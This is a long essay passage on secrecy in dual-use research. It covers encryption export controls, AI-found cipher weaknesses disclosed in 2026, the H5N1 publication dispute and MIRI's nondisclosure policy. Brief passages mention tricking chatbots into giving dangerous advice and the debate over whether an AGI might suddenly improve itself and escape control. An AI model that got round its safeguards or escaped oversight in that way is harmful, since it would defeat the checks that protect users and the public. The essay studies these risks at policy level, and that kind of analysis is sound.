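The export rules that Meyer had cited were still in force in 1994. Under them, the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook with the source code of several ciphers printed in it, but refused to let him export the same code on a disk.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, since programmers use it to express ideas to one another, and later that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It then withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before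 the rehearing. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. He had won in practice, but the case left no binding appellate ruling to apply to later proposals to ban the publication of AI algorithms.

By then American companies were losing business to foreign competitors that could sell strong encryption freely. The controls had deterred some authors and hampered exporters for more than twenty years, but they had not kept the knowledge inside the country.

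### The weaknesses that AI models found

On 5 December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, the names of the affected ciphers and the exact dates of the discoveries, and have restricted access to the findings.

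They did disclose what users need to respond. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Anthropic had published much more openly earlier in the year. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On 30 November the company also published theoretical work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and outside cryptographers judged the work interesting but no threat. Cryptographers can therefore decide what to publish by asking whether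 anyone currently depends on the cipher, which is a fairly clear test. AI researchers have no test this simple for separating safety knowledge from knowledge of how to build general AI.

The public had first heard of the secret findings from the government. On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a second release that day, the NSA (2026) and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true if the attack works but is still very expensive to carry out. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), supported that reading the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic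 research* (Martin, 2026) reported that he called the discovery new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

The NCSC has kept its timetable, which says organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The two companies that know most about the weaknesses have given themselves until mid-2027. Perhaps the NCSC has good reasons for its later date, but a hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on the change can't see the evidence behind either one.

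### What the warnings gave away

A warning that contains enough information for people to act on also helps anyone trying to guess the secret. The NSA had told operators to check their systems for a list of ciphers. Within hours of the announcement, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the list included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods that secures much of the web, but not RSA or a larger curve called P-384. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the announcement credited AI companies and mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

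Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's 2025 guidance had already specified P-384 and long RSA keys, so the new advisory would probably have included the same choices with or without an attack. That is a strong objection to reading much into the list, but there were other hints. Soghoian recounts that the security expert Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one of the curves on Valsorda's list, was broken in the cryptographer's technical sense of the word. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing, in a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

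Nobody has published the attack, and a hint about where to look is much less than a method. But a foreign laboratory with a capable model now knows there is an attack to find and has a plausible idea of where to look, whereas Georgy Flerov had to infer as much from the absence of papers in physics journals.

Soghoian complains that the secrecy has kept the wrong people uninformed. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised silence, so everyone else has only partial information, and he fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed change that takes important systems down. He also raises the possibility that the NSA found the same weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use. If so, the agency could have prevented the rush by disclosing them. He has no evidence of this, and outsiders cannot check. Knodel (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of the week's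 alarm in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, arguing that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

Another option was to stop searching for attacks. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a 30 November report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. He feared a result that could "melt the internet". In their joint statement, the companies defend the search on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued in *Fortune* that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. GCHQ's history supports her argument, since its lead lasted only a few years even when the outsiders were a handful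 of academics working by hand. Two companies have now found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not disclosed whether they found the same ones.

### Why ciphers can have a patch

The companies are using a version of staged disclosure, the usual practice for security flaws in software. The finder first tells the people who can repair the flaw, gives them a fixed time (Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days), and publishes the details once users have had a chance to install the repair. The details have to stay secret only until then. After that, an attacker who reads them learns how to break a version that careful users have stopped using, while other engineers learn how to avoid the mistake.

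A mathematical weakness takes longer to deal with because it can't be repaired, so users have to replace the cipher. The US standards agency, NIST, had already published post-quantum replacements in 2024, and many organisations were moving to them because of quantum computers. According to Whitehouse, these replacements already protect about 70% of British internet traffic. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, unless it undermined all the hard problems on which ciphers rely. In that case, users would have no replacement to switch to, and staged disclosure could not proceed to its second stage.

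Even a good replacement cipher cannot protect everything. The NSA warns that some hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a new cipher will not protect those copies.

Some flaws in AI systems can be patched. If a researcher finds a way to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, the company that runs it can fix the fault on its own computers before the researcher publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI are similarly strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used ciphers. But this works only for models that the developer still controls, not for trained weights that strangers have downloaded or models built elsewhere, and the joint statement includes a warning that "American labs are not the only research labs".

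Knowledge of how to build AGI is a harder case still. Suppose a company discovers a training method that would let a small team build AGI, and keeps it secret. No update that others install would stop the method from working. Society could use the delay to protect itself against particular things an AGI might do, as it is now doing with codebreaking, but it would need to identify them in advance. The closest thing to a general patch would be a reliable and cheap way to make AGI safe. If one existed, it might be reasonable to publish the training method along with it.

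A bank that changes its cipher protects itself, so it has a reason to make the change, and the new cipher works whether or not the attacker cooperates. A safety method for AGI would have to be adopted by the builder, while much of the risk would fall on everyone else. Publishing the training method would be safe only if every capable builder also used the safety method, including those who thought it slowed them down. The balance between what attackers and defenders gain from publication, which researchers later examined for language models such as GPT-2, is therefore likely to be worse for AGI than for ciphers. Until a safety method exists, a company that withholds knowledge of how to build AGI cannot say when it will be safe to publish it.

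## Biology: the dispute over the H5N1 influenza papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 two laboratories altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Nobody could say when the world would be ready for a pandemic of this virus, so journals could not simply delay the papers until it was safe to publish, as researchers can delay publishing an attack on a cipher until its users have switched to a new one. The US government therefore planned for journals to print the conclusions and for only people who needed the methods to receive them, but the plan lasted little more than three months.

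### The two studies

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that lives mainly in birds and occasionally infects people. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese thought these figures made the virus look deadlier than it was, because people with mild infections don't go to hospital and so aren't counted. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that the available blood surveys supported a fatality rate of 30% to 80%, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Even a rate of 1% would mean ten million deaths if a billion people caught the virus.

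The death toll was low because H5N1 rarely passed from one person to another, and nobody knew whether it could change enough to spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both groups.

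Supporters of publication expected that laboratories testing viruses from birds could look for the same genetic changes and give early warning of a dangerous strain. They also expected that health officials could use the results to choose strains for vaccines and decide how much vaccine to stockpile.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any security review. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him as calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The public therefore already knew such a virus was possible when officials began to consider what to withhold.

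### The decision and its reversal

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. The board could only give advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, note that the board had judged one earlier case, in 2005, when it quickly supported publishing government scientists' synthesis of the 1918 flu virus.

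This time the members voted unanimously against full publication. On 20 December 2011 the government announced their advice to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members explained their reasoning in *Science*, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the world could prepare for a pandemic once it knew one was possible, and that the details would mostly add to the danger. In Bostrom's terms, they were willing to accept an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard.

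The government promised to create a secure way to give the details to people who legitimately needed them. The journals and authors agreed to the cuts on condition that it did so, according to Scientific American's *Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work*.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. Kawaoka still opposed the cuts. In an article summarised in Medical Xpress' *Flu transmission work is urgent* (2012), he argued that making scientists apply individually for the details would burden legitimate researchers and delay their work, without keeping the information from people who wanted to do harm. His virus had not killed the ferrets. When CIDRAP reported this in *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), it could not get the board to explain why it had treated his paper like Fouchier's.

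The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the two researchers, journal editors and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" because nobody could set up a system of controlled access quickly enough. Some also thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing, since the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication after a delay, but Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, did not support this recommendation. In CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), the risk consultant Peter Sandman said that scientists dominated the meeting and that the WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement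 on sharing viruses, so both the scientists and the WHO had reasons to oppose restrictions.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then the authors had revised and clarified their papers, and the members heard unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further corrections.

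NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes a disagreement that was partly about what Fouchier's experiment had shown. The majority believed that his mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not directly help an attacker. The minority believed that the mutations did produce such a virus. The experts were still split two to one after reading the paper and questioning Fouchier.

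The government accepted the board's new advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper at the start of May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both journals had expected to publish in mid-March, so the details in Kawaoka's paper came out about seven weeks late and those in Fouchier's about three months late. The pause in research lasted about a year.

### Why the middle course failed

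Ken Berns, a member of the board, said that new evidence was only part of the reason for the reversal. He explains in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for sending the details to the people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The board no longer had a workable alternative to publication, so its reversal is weak evidence that the papers were safe to publish.

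American law did not provide for a partly secret paper. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, left fundamental research either open or classified. Classifying the H5N1 work would have been impractical because the researchers had done it in ordinary laboratories with no secrecy rules. Export controls were a further obstacle, since in the United States they can apply to unpublished results, and researchers then need a licence even to discuss those results with foreigners. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, these controls would have kept the H5N1 details from foreign health agencies, which were among those the plan was meant to serve.

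Trust was as much of a problem as law. After years of difficult negotiation, poor countries where H5N1 circulated had recently agreed to provide virus samples in return for a share of the benefits. Members of the board worried that those countries would see the United States as withholding information that might protect their people. Losing a country's samples could have harmed surveillance more than leaving out the details.

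Gregory Breit's wartime committee had successfully limited the circulation of uranium papers in 1940, but nearly all the papers' readers were physicists in one country who shared the committee's aims. The H5N1 details would have had to reach health laboratories on several continents. An organisation would have had to decide who qualified, send the material securely and deal with leaks, and participants at the WHO meeting could not agree which organisation that should be. In March the board urged the government to build such a system before the next case.

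### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also faced export controls from his own government. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament on 7 March 2012 that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit. The rules were meant to stop the spread of weapons, and the government was applying them to a scientific manuscript. Fouchier therefore needed a permit to publish the paper in *Science*, an American journal.

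Fouchier at first intended to publish without a licence, which was punishable by up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. His employer sued to establish that scientists did not need one. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in July 2015, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

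The main legal question therefore stayed open. European export rules cover applied research but exempt fundamental research, and an experiment that makes a virus evolve to show how it might do so is arguably both. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program had also ended without a binding ruling. The Dutch government approved the whole paper, so the licence did not keep the details from anyone.

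### Did publication reduce the risk?

People who favoured publication pointed out that H5N1 was already evolving in birds, regardless of what the journals published. Laboratories can't watch for a genetic change they don't know about, and secrecy might have kept them from getting the samples they needed. When the researchers ended their pause, they argued in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that the benefits of the work outweighed the risks because an H5N1 virus that could spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway.

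The board's minority answered that the wild virus might evolve along a different path, so officials who concentrated on the published mutations could miss more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. An attacker, however, could use the information without waiting for surveillance to improve. Publication could also lead more laboratories to repeat the work and so increase the chance of an accident. The board had considered that danger in December but had given more weight to deliberate misuse.

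There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak to either paper, but fourteen years without a known case is weak evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe. The benefits are also hard to show. Even the majority wrote, about surveillance, that "more research needs to be conducted to validate these ideas."

The minority seems to have been right that the immediate benefits were small. But the case for redaction was also weak, because the techniques were familiar and two groups had reached similar results at about the same time. Either group could still have published if the other had kept quiet, as in the unilateralist's curse. Withholding the details might have slowed a less skilled attacker, but it probably would not have slowed an expert for long.

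### Control before the experiment

The board thought the review had come too late, and wrote that researchers and officials should deal with dual-use problems early, "rather than after the research has been conducted". Before an experiment begins, a funding agency can refuse to pay for it, and there is no result to keep secret. By the time Fouchier submitted his paper, he had described the result at a conference and the altered virus was in a freezer in Rotterdam. Redacting the paper could not have reduced the risk that the virus would escape. On the day the board met in March 2012, the US government issued a policy requiring regular reviews of federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens.

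Later governments revised the policy several times, and the current one is much stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful in ways that could seriously hurt society. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for such research. The ban covers work that makes a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts, so it would probably have covered both H5N1 studies. An independent body must review borderline proposals before an agency funds them, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

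The policy leaves publication decisions largely to journals and encourages them to consider extra review for sensitive manuscripts. However, it counts information hazards among the harms that can make research too dangerous to fund.

Early control has a serious drawback, because anyone applying a rule before an experiment has to guess the result. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American rules, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy's practical effect was so uncertain that it could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

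The ban also applies only to federally funded research, although the government is exploring ways to cover private research. A similar rule for AI would not cover most of the important work, since the leading companies fund it themselves.

### Data for training biological AI

The policy does not ban purely computational research, even research that designs new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor the field instead. Some scientists want to go further and control the biological data used to train AI models. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering.

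In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter controls than the last. The level depends more on what the data could enable a model to do than on which pathogen they describe. Most biological data would remain open, and the tightest limits would apply to a small amount of new data linking a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes immunity.

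Some evidence suggests that such limits would work. Two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of the training. But a developer who already has the data can add them back, so the proposal concentrates on data that nobody has released yet.

The scheme would need the kind of controlled access that the government failed to build in 2012. Its supporters now have better precedents in medical research, where approved scientists already use such systems to study sensitive health records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the AI models themselves, with stricter checks on users as the risk rises. It is unclear whether such checks could keep up with an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19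 response?* (2026) raises that objection to the data levels, and even emergency reviews under the new federal policy may take 30 days.

Other proposals would control materials. Someone who has a dangerous genetic sequence still has to turn it into DNA, and many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists in asking Congress to require these companies to screen orders, arguing that AI may give more people the knowledge to make biological weapons. This resembles the argument for guarding plutonium instead of bomb designs. The government has since introduced screening for researchers with federal grants, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the screening will not cover other buyers until Congress acts.

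## The Singularity Institute and MIRI: sharing safety theory, withholding the rest

The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that took the name MIRI in 2013, began to ask what it should publish about AGI when nobody knew how to build it. The physicists of 1939 and the virologists of 2011, by contrast, already had a dangerous result when they argued about publishing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent mind would be more moral. He later decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on what he called "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that acts for the benefit of humans.

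### Deciding case by case

In online discussions around 2011, people close to the institute thought that researchers should probably not work out in public how to build a powerful AI. But they saw no reason not to involve as many good researchers as possible in moral psychology and meta-ethics (the study of what moral claims mean), since somebody would have to decide what a Friendly AI should value.

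A sceptic doubted that the institute could share its safety theory while withholding the rest, arguing that an AGI's values would have to be expressed in mathematics and that outside philosophers might contribute little if they could not see it. The sceptic also wondered whether a visitor could walk into the institute's house, plug in a USB stick and leave with the draft of an AGI.

In early 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, described a more flexible policy of deciding case by case whether to keep research secret. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to decide about one result. Many questions carried so little risk that anyone could discuss them, and Yudkowsky was writing a public series on open problems in Friendly AI. Muehlhauser did not expect the institute to build the first AGI. He hoped to form strong relationships with the people who might,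 and to share its safety research with them while watching for information hazards. He thought it was too early for a wider campaign, because the institute's arguments and results were not yet good enough to persuade even a tenth of the most intelligent AI researchers.

This was almost purely selective publicity, but a critic who had talked to the institute's staff described a problem with it. The staff believed that nobody could add safety to a finished AGI, so a theory of Friendly AI would have to include decisions about the system's basic design. Another builder could save a lot of work by copying those decisions. If the staff were right, the most valuable safety theory would also be knowledge of how to build AGI, and case-by-case review would work only if the reviewers could recognise that knowledge.

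Sotala, who worked at MIRI, and Yampolskiy listed regulation among the five approaches they found most promising for the medium term, mainly because they thought an arms race to build AGI was one of the worst things that could happen. Control of publication was a small part of this regulation. A proposed treaty would oversee scientific papers, and if a panel of experts decided that a line of research raised a "reasonable level of concern", states would have to regulate or even suspend it.

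They also saw that such rules would need the support of the people who had to follow them. Developers who thought the fears were overblown might follow the wording of the rules but not their purpose. This is a particular problem for rules about publication, because an inspector can't easily tell what a researcher has left out of a paper, or should have. MIRI's staff shared the fear, so a voluntary policy had a better chance there than almost anywhere else.

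### The case for building AGI in the open

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, once held the title of Director of Research at the institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, funded the launch of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. The institute later dropped the project and came to prefer closed development.

In October 2010 Goertzel explained his disagreement in an essay on the website of IEET, an emerging-technology think tank. He called the institute's central belief the "Scary Idea": anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel agreed that a person who believed this should not build AGI or publish theories of how to build it, but he did not believe it. He thought human values were fairly robust, and that an AGI was very unlikely to improve itself suddenly and uncontrollably before it had obviously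 reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because "safety" is hard to define mathematically and a system with limited computing power would probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. Waiting for a proof might mean waiting forever. He wanted researchers to build simple early systems, such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, and to study their ethics by experiment. People would then have much better evidence than they had in 2010 for deciding whether to continue or pause.

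Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, compared open and closed development. They expected outsiders to find faults that a closed team would miss, as they do with open-source software. They also thought a secretive elite offered poor protection against malicious people, since its leaders might be corrupt, somebody might seize its work by force, or a member might defect. They argued that terrorists made little use of the plentiful dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because people with the skill to turn it into working systems seldom join them. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could measure how much safety this shortage of skilled recruits provides.

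They did not claim to have proved that openness is safer, and one of their own scenarios shows why it might not be. Openness could help both a cautious team that used OpenCog's code to build an AGI that watched for dangerous projects and a hastier team that used the same code to build an AGI that rapidly improved itself.

The two sides disagreed mainly about a factual question, whether early AGI systems would improve gradually or one might suddenly escape control. In the first case, researchers can learn from the systems, and it helps to have more people examining them. In the second, the experiments themselves are dangerous, and publishing the code lets more people run them. Goertzel's prediction that researchers would learn about safety from imperfect working systems has held up well, because much of today's safety research consists of tests on existing models. His argument about finding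 faults has held up less well. A programmer can read OpenCog's code, but the behaviour of a modern neural network depends on billions of weights, and nobody can find its faults just by reading them.

### MIRI closes its research

In November 2018 MIRI stopped deciding case by case what to publish. Soares (2018), its executive director, announced in a statement written with other staff that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular expected benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the move was useful if only because it would generate "data for the community" about the consequences.

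MIRI was working on what Soares called "deconfusion", which means getting to where people can think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can learn to think about clearly, because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization" and "alignment". In 2017 it also began looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and control than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors.

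Soares gave five reasons for the policy, and three of them were about time. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Its researchers could work faster if they did not have to explain and defend their intuitions to a wide audience. And outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. Soares compared these ideas to the notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations that James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for Maxwell's equations instead of reading Faraday's notes.

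His other two reasons were about danger. Insights into safety might also help people build AGI, and MIRI's researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. The policy also let them wait until somebody wanted to publish an idea before considering whether it was dangerous, whereas they had previously felt obliged to do so before sharing it with a colleague. Waiting saved effort even if the fear turned out to be unfounded.

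Only part of the policy was a safety measure. The reasons about time would apply just as well to a group that did not fear AGI. Soares pointed out that start-up founders often find it easier to concentrate when they work in secret.

### Researchers who censor themselves

The argument that secrecy helps researchers think freely is unusual, because in most of the older cases secrecy slowed research down. Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers, himself included, tended to "flinch away" from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. They could not examine every idea, since one might take five or ten years to show where it led. He feared they were avoiding a large area that might contain most of the insights they needed.

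MIRI had tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a tedious approval process and the active support of all present. Researchers reported that their discussions there ranged more widely. This is some evidence for the policy, but it is self-reported, and a few days in a quiet place with good colleagues might have had the same effect without any secrecy. In 2020, when many of the staff moved to the countryside to live and work together during the pandemic, they again reported surprisingly large benefits.

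Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, remembered the secrecy very differently. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, on the grounds that an honest discussion could make it arrive sooner.

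Taylor was describing the period before Soares announced the policy, and the rules may have changed. If they stayed in force, they worked against one of the policy's main benefits, which was that colleagues could share ideas first and judge the danger later. Some readers of her essay thought any organisation with real secrets needs such rules, while others pointed out that just knowing who had a secret project would hardly help anyone build AGI.

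### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why MIRI could not simply publish its safety research and withhold the rest.

Computers round off most numbers, so their answers contain small errors. In interval arithmetic, the computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a measurement lies somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root must lie between 1.378 and 1.450. The computer returns both bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. The method takes more work than ordinary arithmetic, so discovering it would not help anyone make a computer faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible and encourage AI developers to use them.

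Probability and statistics, by contrast, were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Yet probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. The mathematicians who developed the theory could not have foreseen its use in machine learning. Similarly, if MIRI found a theory of how to aim a powerful AI at a chosen goal, it might later help people make AI more powerful. Soares thought it was much less clear that MIRI should publish an insight of this sort.

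Researchers cannot easily tell which kind of insight they have found. Soares concluded that MIRI should be cautious about releasing any new insight and might have to wait a very long time before releasing it. His fear was reasonable, since other groups' published safety methods did later help companies make AI systems more useful. But the example of probability theory also shows how much people can lose by being cautious. It took centuries to go from the mathematics of gambling to programs that recognise cats, and the theory was enormously useful in the meantime. A policy that would have kept it secret is flawed unless the eventual danger is very great.

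Soares also saw that the danger of publishing MIRI's theories depends on how soon AGI arrives. A new theory takes time to influence engineers, so if existing methods were already close to producing AGI, MIRI's work could hardly speed up its arrival. He did not want to rely on this, because MIRI's researchers disagreed about how much time was left. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of them expected AGI within ten years, and by Soares's argument, publishing is less risky the sooner AGI arrives.

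### Withholding safety theory itself

Muehlhauser's rule depended on MIRI being able to separate safety knowledge from knowledge of how to build AGI. Under its 2018 policy, MIRI stopped relying on that separation for most new work. It withheld even research meant purely for safety, because it could not rule out that the research would help someone build AGI. This protects against mistakes in telling the two kinds of knowledge apart, but it defeats much of the purpose of selective publicity, because developers cannot use safety theory they have never seen.

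MIRI did not intend to withhold its results forever. Soares accepted that they would have to reach the people who build AI to do any good. In the meantime, MIRI could decide which findings to develop and whether to share them with the general public, other closed research groups, or a security-conscious project committed to the common good. He also acknowledged that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

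The default of secrecy also made it more likely that harmless, useful results would stay secret, because someone had to argue for their release and Soares had told researchers who were in a hurry to give explanation a lower priority. At the closed retreats, release needed everyone's support, so one person's mistaken objection could block a safe result, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

### Objections and replies

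Soares listed many of the objections himself. With less published work, MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, to get useful criticism from outsiders, and to convince donors that it deserved their money. He promised to work on recruitment but did not expect to reduce most of the other problems.

Soares was less worried about failing to help other researchers, because few of them were using MIRI's ideas. MIRI's best-known recent result, logical induction, is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. AI engineers had no use for it, and Soares often found that people who had read MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had written them.

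That reply works better for engineers than for the few people studying the same problems. A graduate student planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI tries to do complained that it might duplicate results MIRI already had. Another reader pointed out that MIRI's future recruits were probably still students, who would learn the subject from whatever MIRI published. This reader thought rough notes would be enough, since dedicated readers would work through them. Soares agreed that the loss of collaboration was real, but could offer such people little except an invitation to get in touch or apply for a job.

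Outsiders could not check whether the research was any good, and this was the hardest objection to answer. Critics had raised it years earlier, joking about a donor who backs away after hearing that all of the institute's progress is secret. One of them added that amateurs with nothing to show would also benefit from saying their work was too dangerous to publish. The claim was not evidence either way, so donors had to rely on MIRI's reputation and its earlier papers. Enough of them did that MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

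The complaint came up again when MIRI (2025) asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader suggested that, for each project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still reveal roughly what kind of project it was, how many hours it had taken and whether it was still going. An employee replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI did not publish full lists of its work. The employee said MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unlikely ideas without justifying each one, and that donors who preferred to pay for a definite product should give less to MIRI. This is a reasonable thing to tell donors, but it does not give them the way to check MIRI's work that they were asking for. The reader's proposal would have revealed little that could help anyone build AGI.

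### How the research went

In December 2019 MIRI still felt that it was making "steady progress" on the research it had begun in 2017, although the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. One problem was that the work was going too slowly for people who believed they had a deadline. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling the project back and looking for new approaches. Some researchers left, and others stayed to try to rescue the project.

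Soares did not mention secrecy as a possible cause, but it may have been one, since an outside mathematician might have noticed a flaw in the theory sooner. Outsiders might also have ignored or misunderstood the work, as Soares thought they had done with MIRI's earlier papers.

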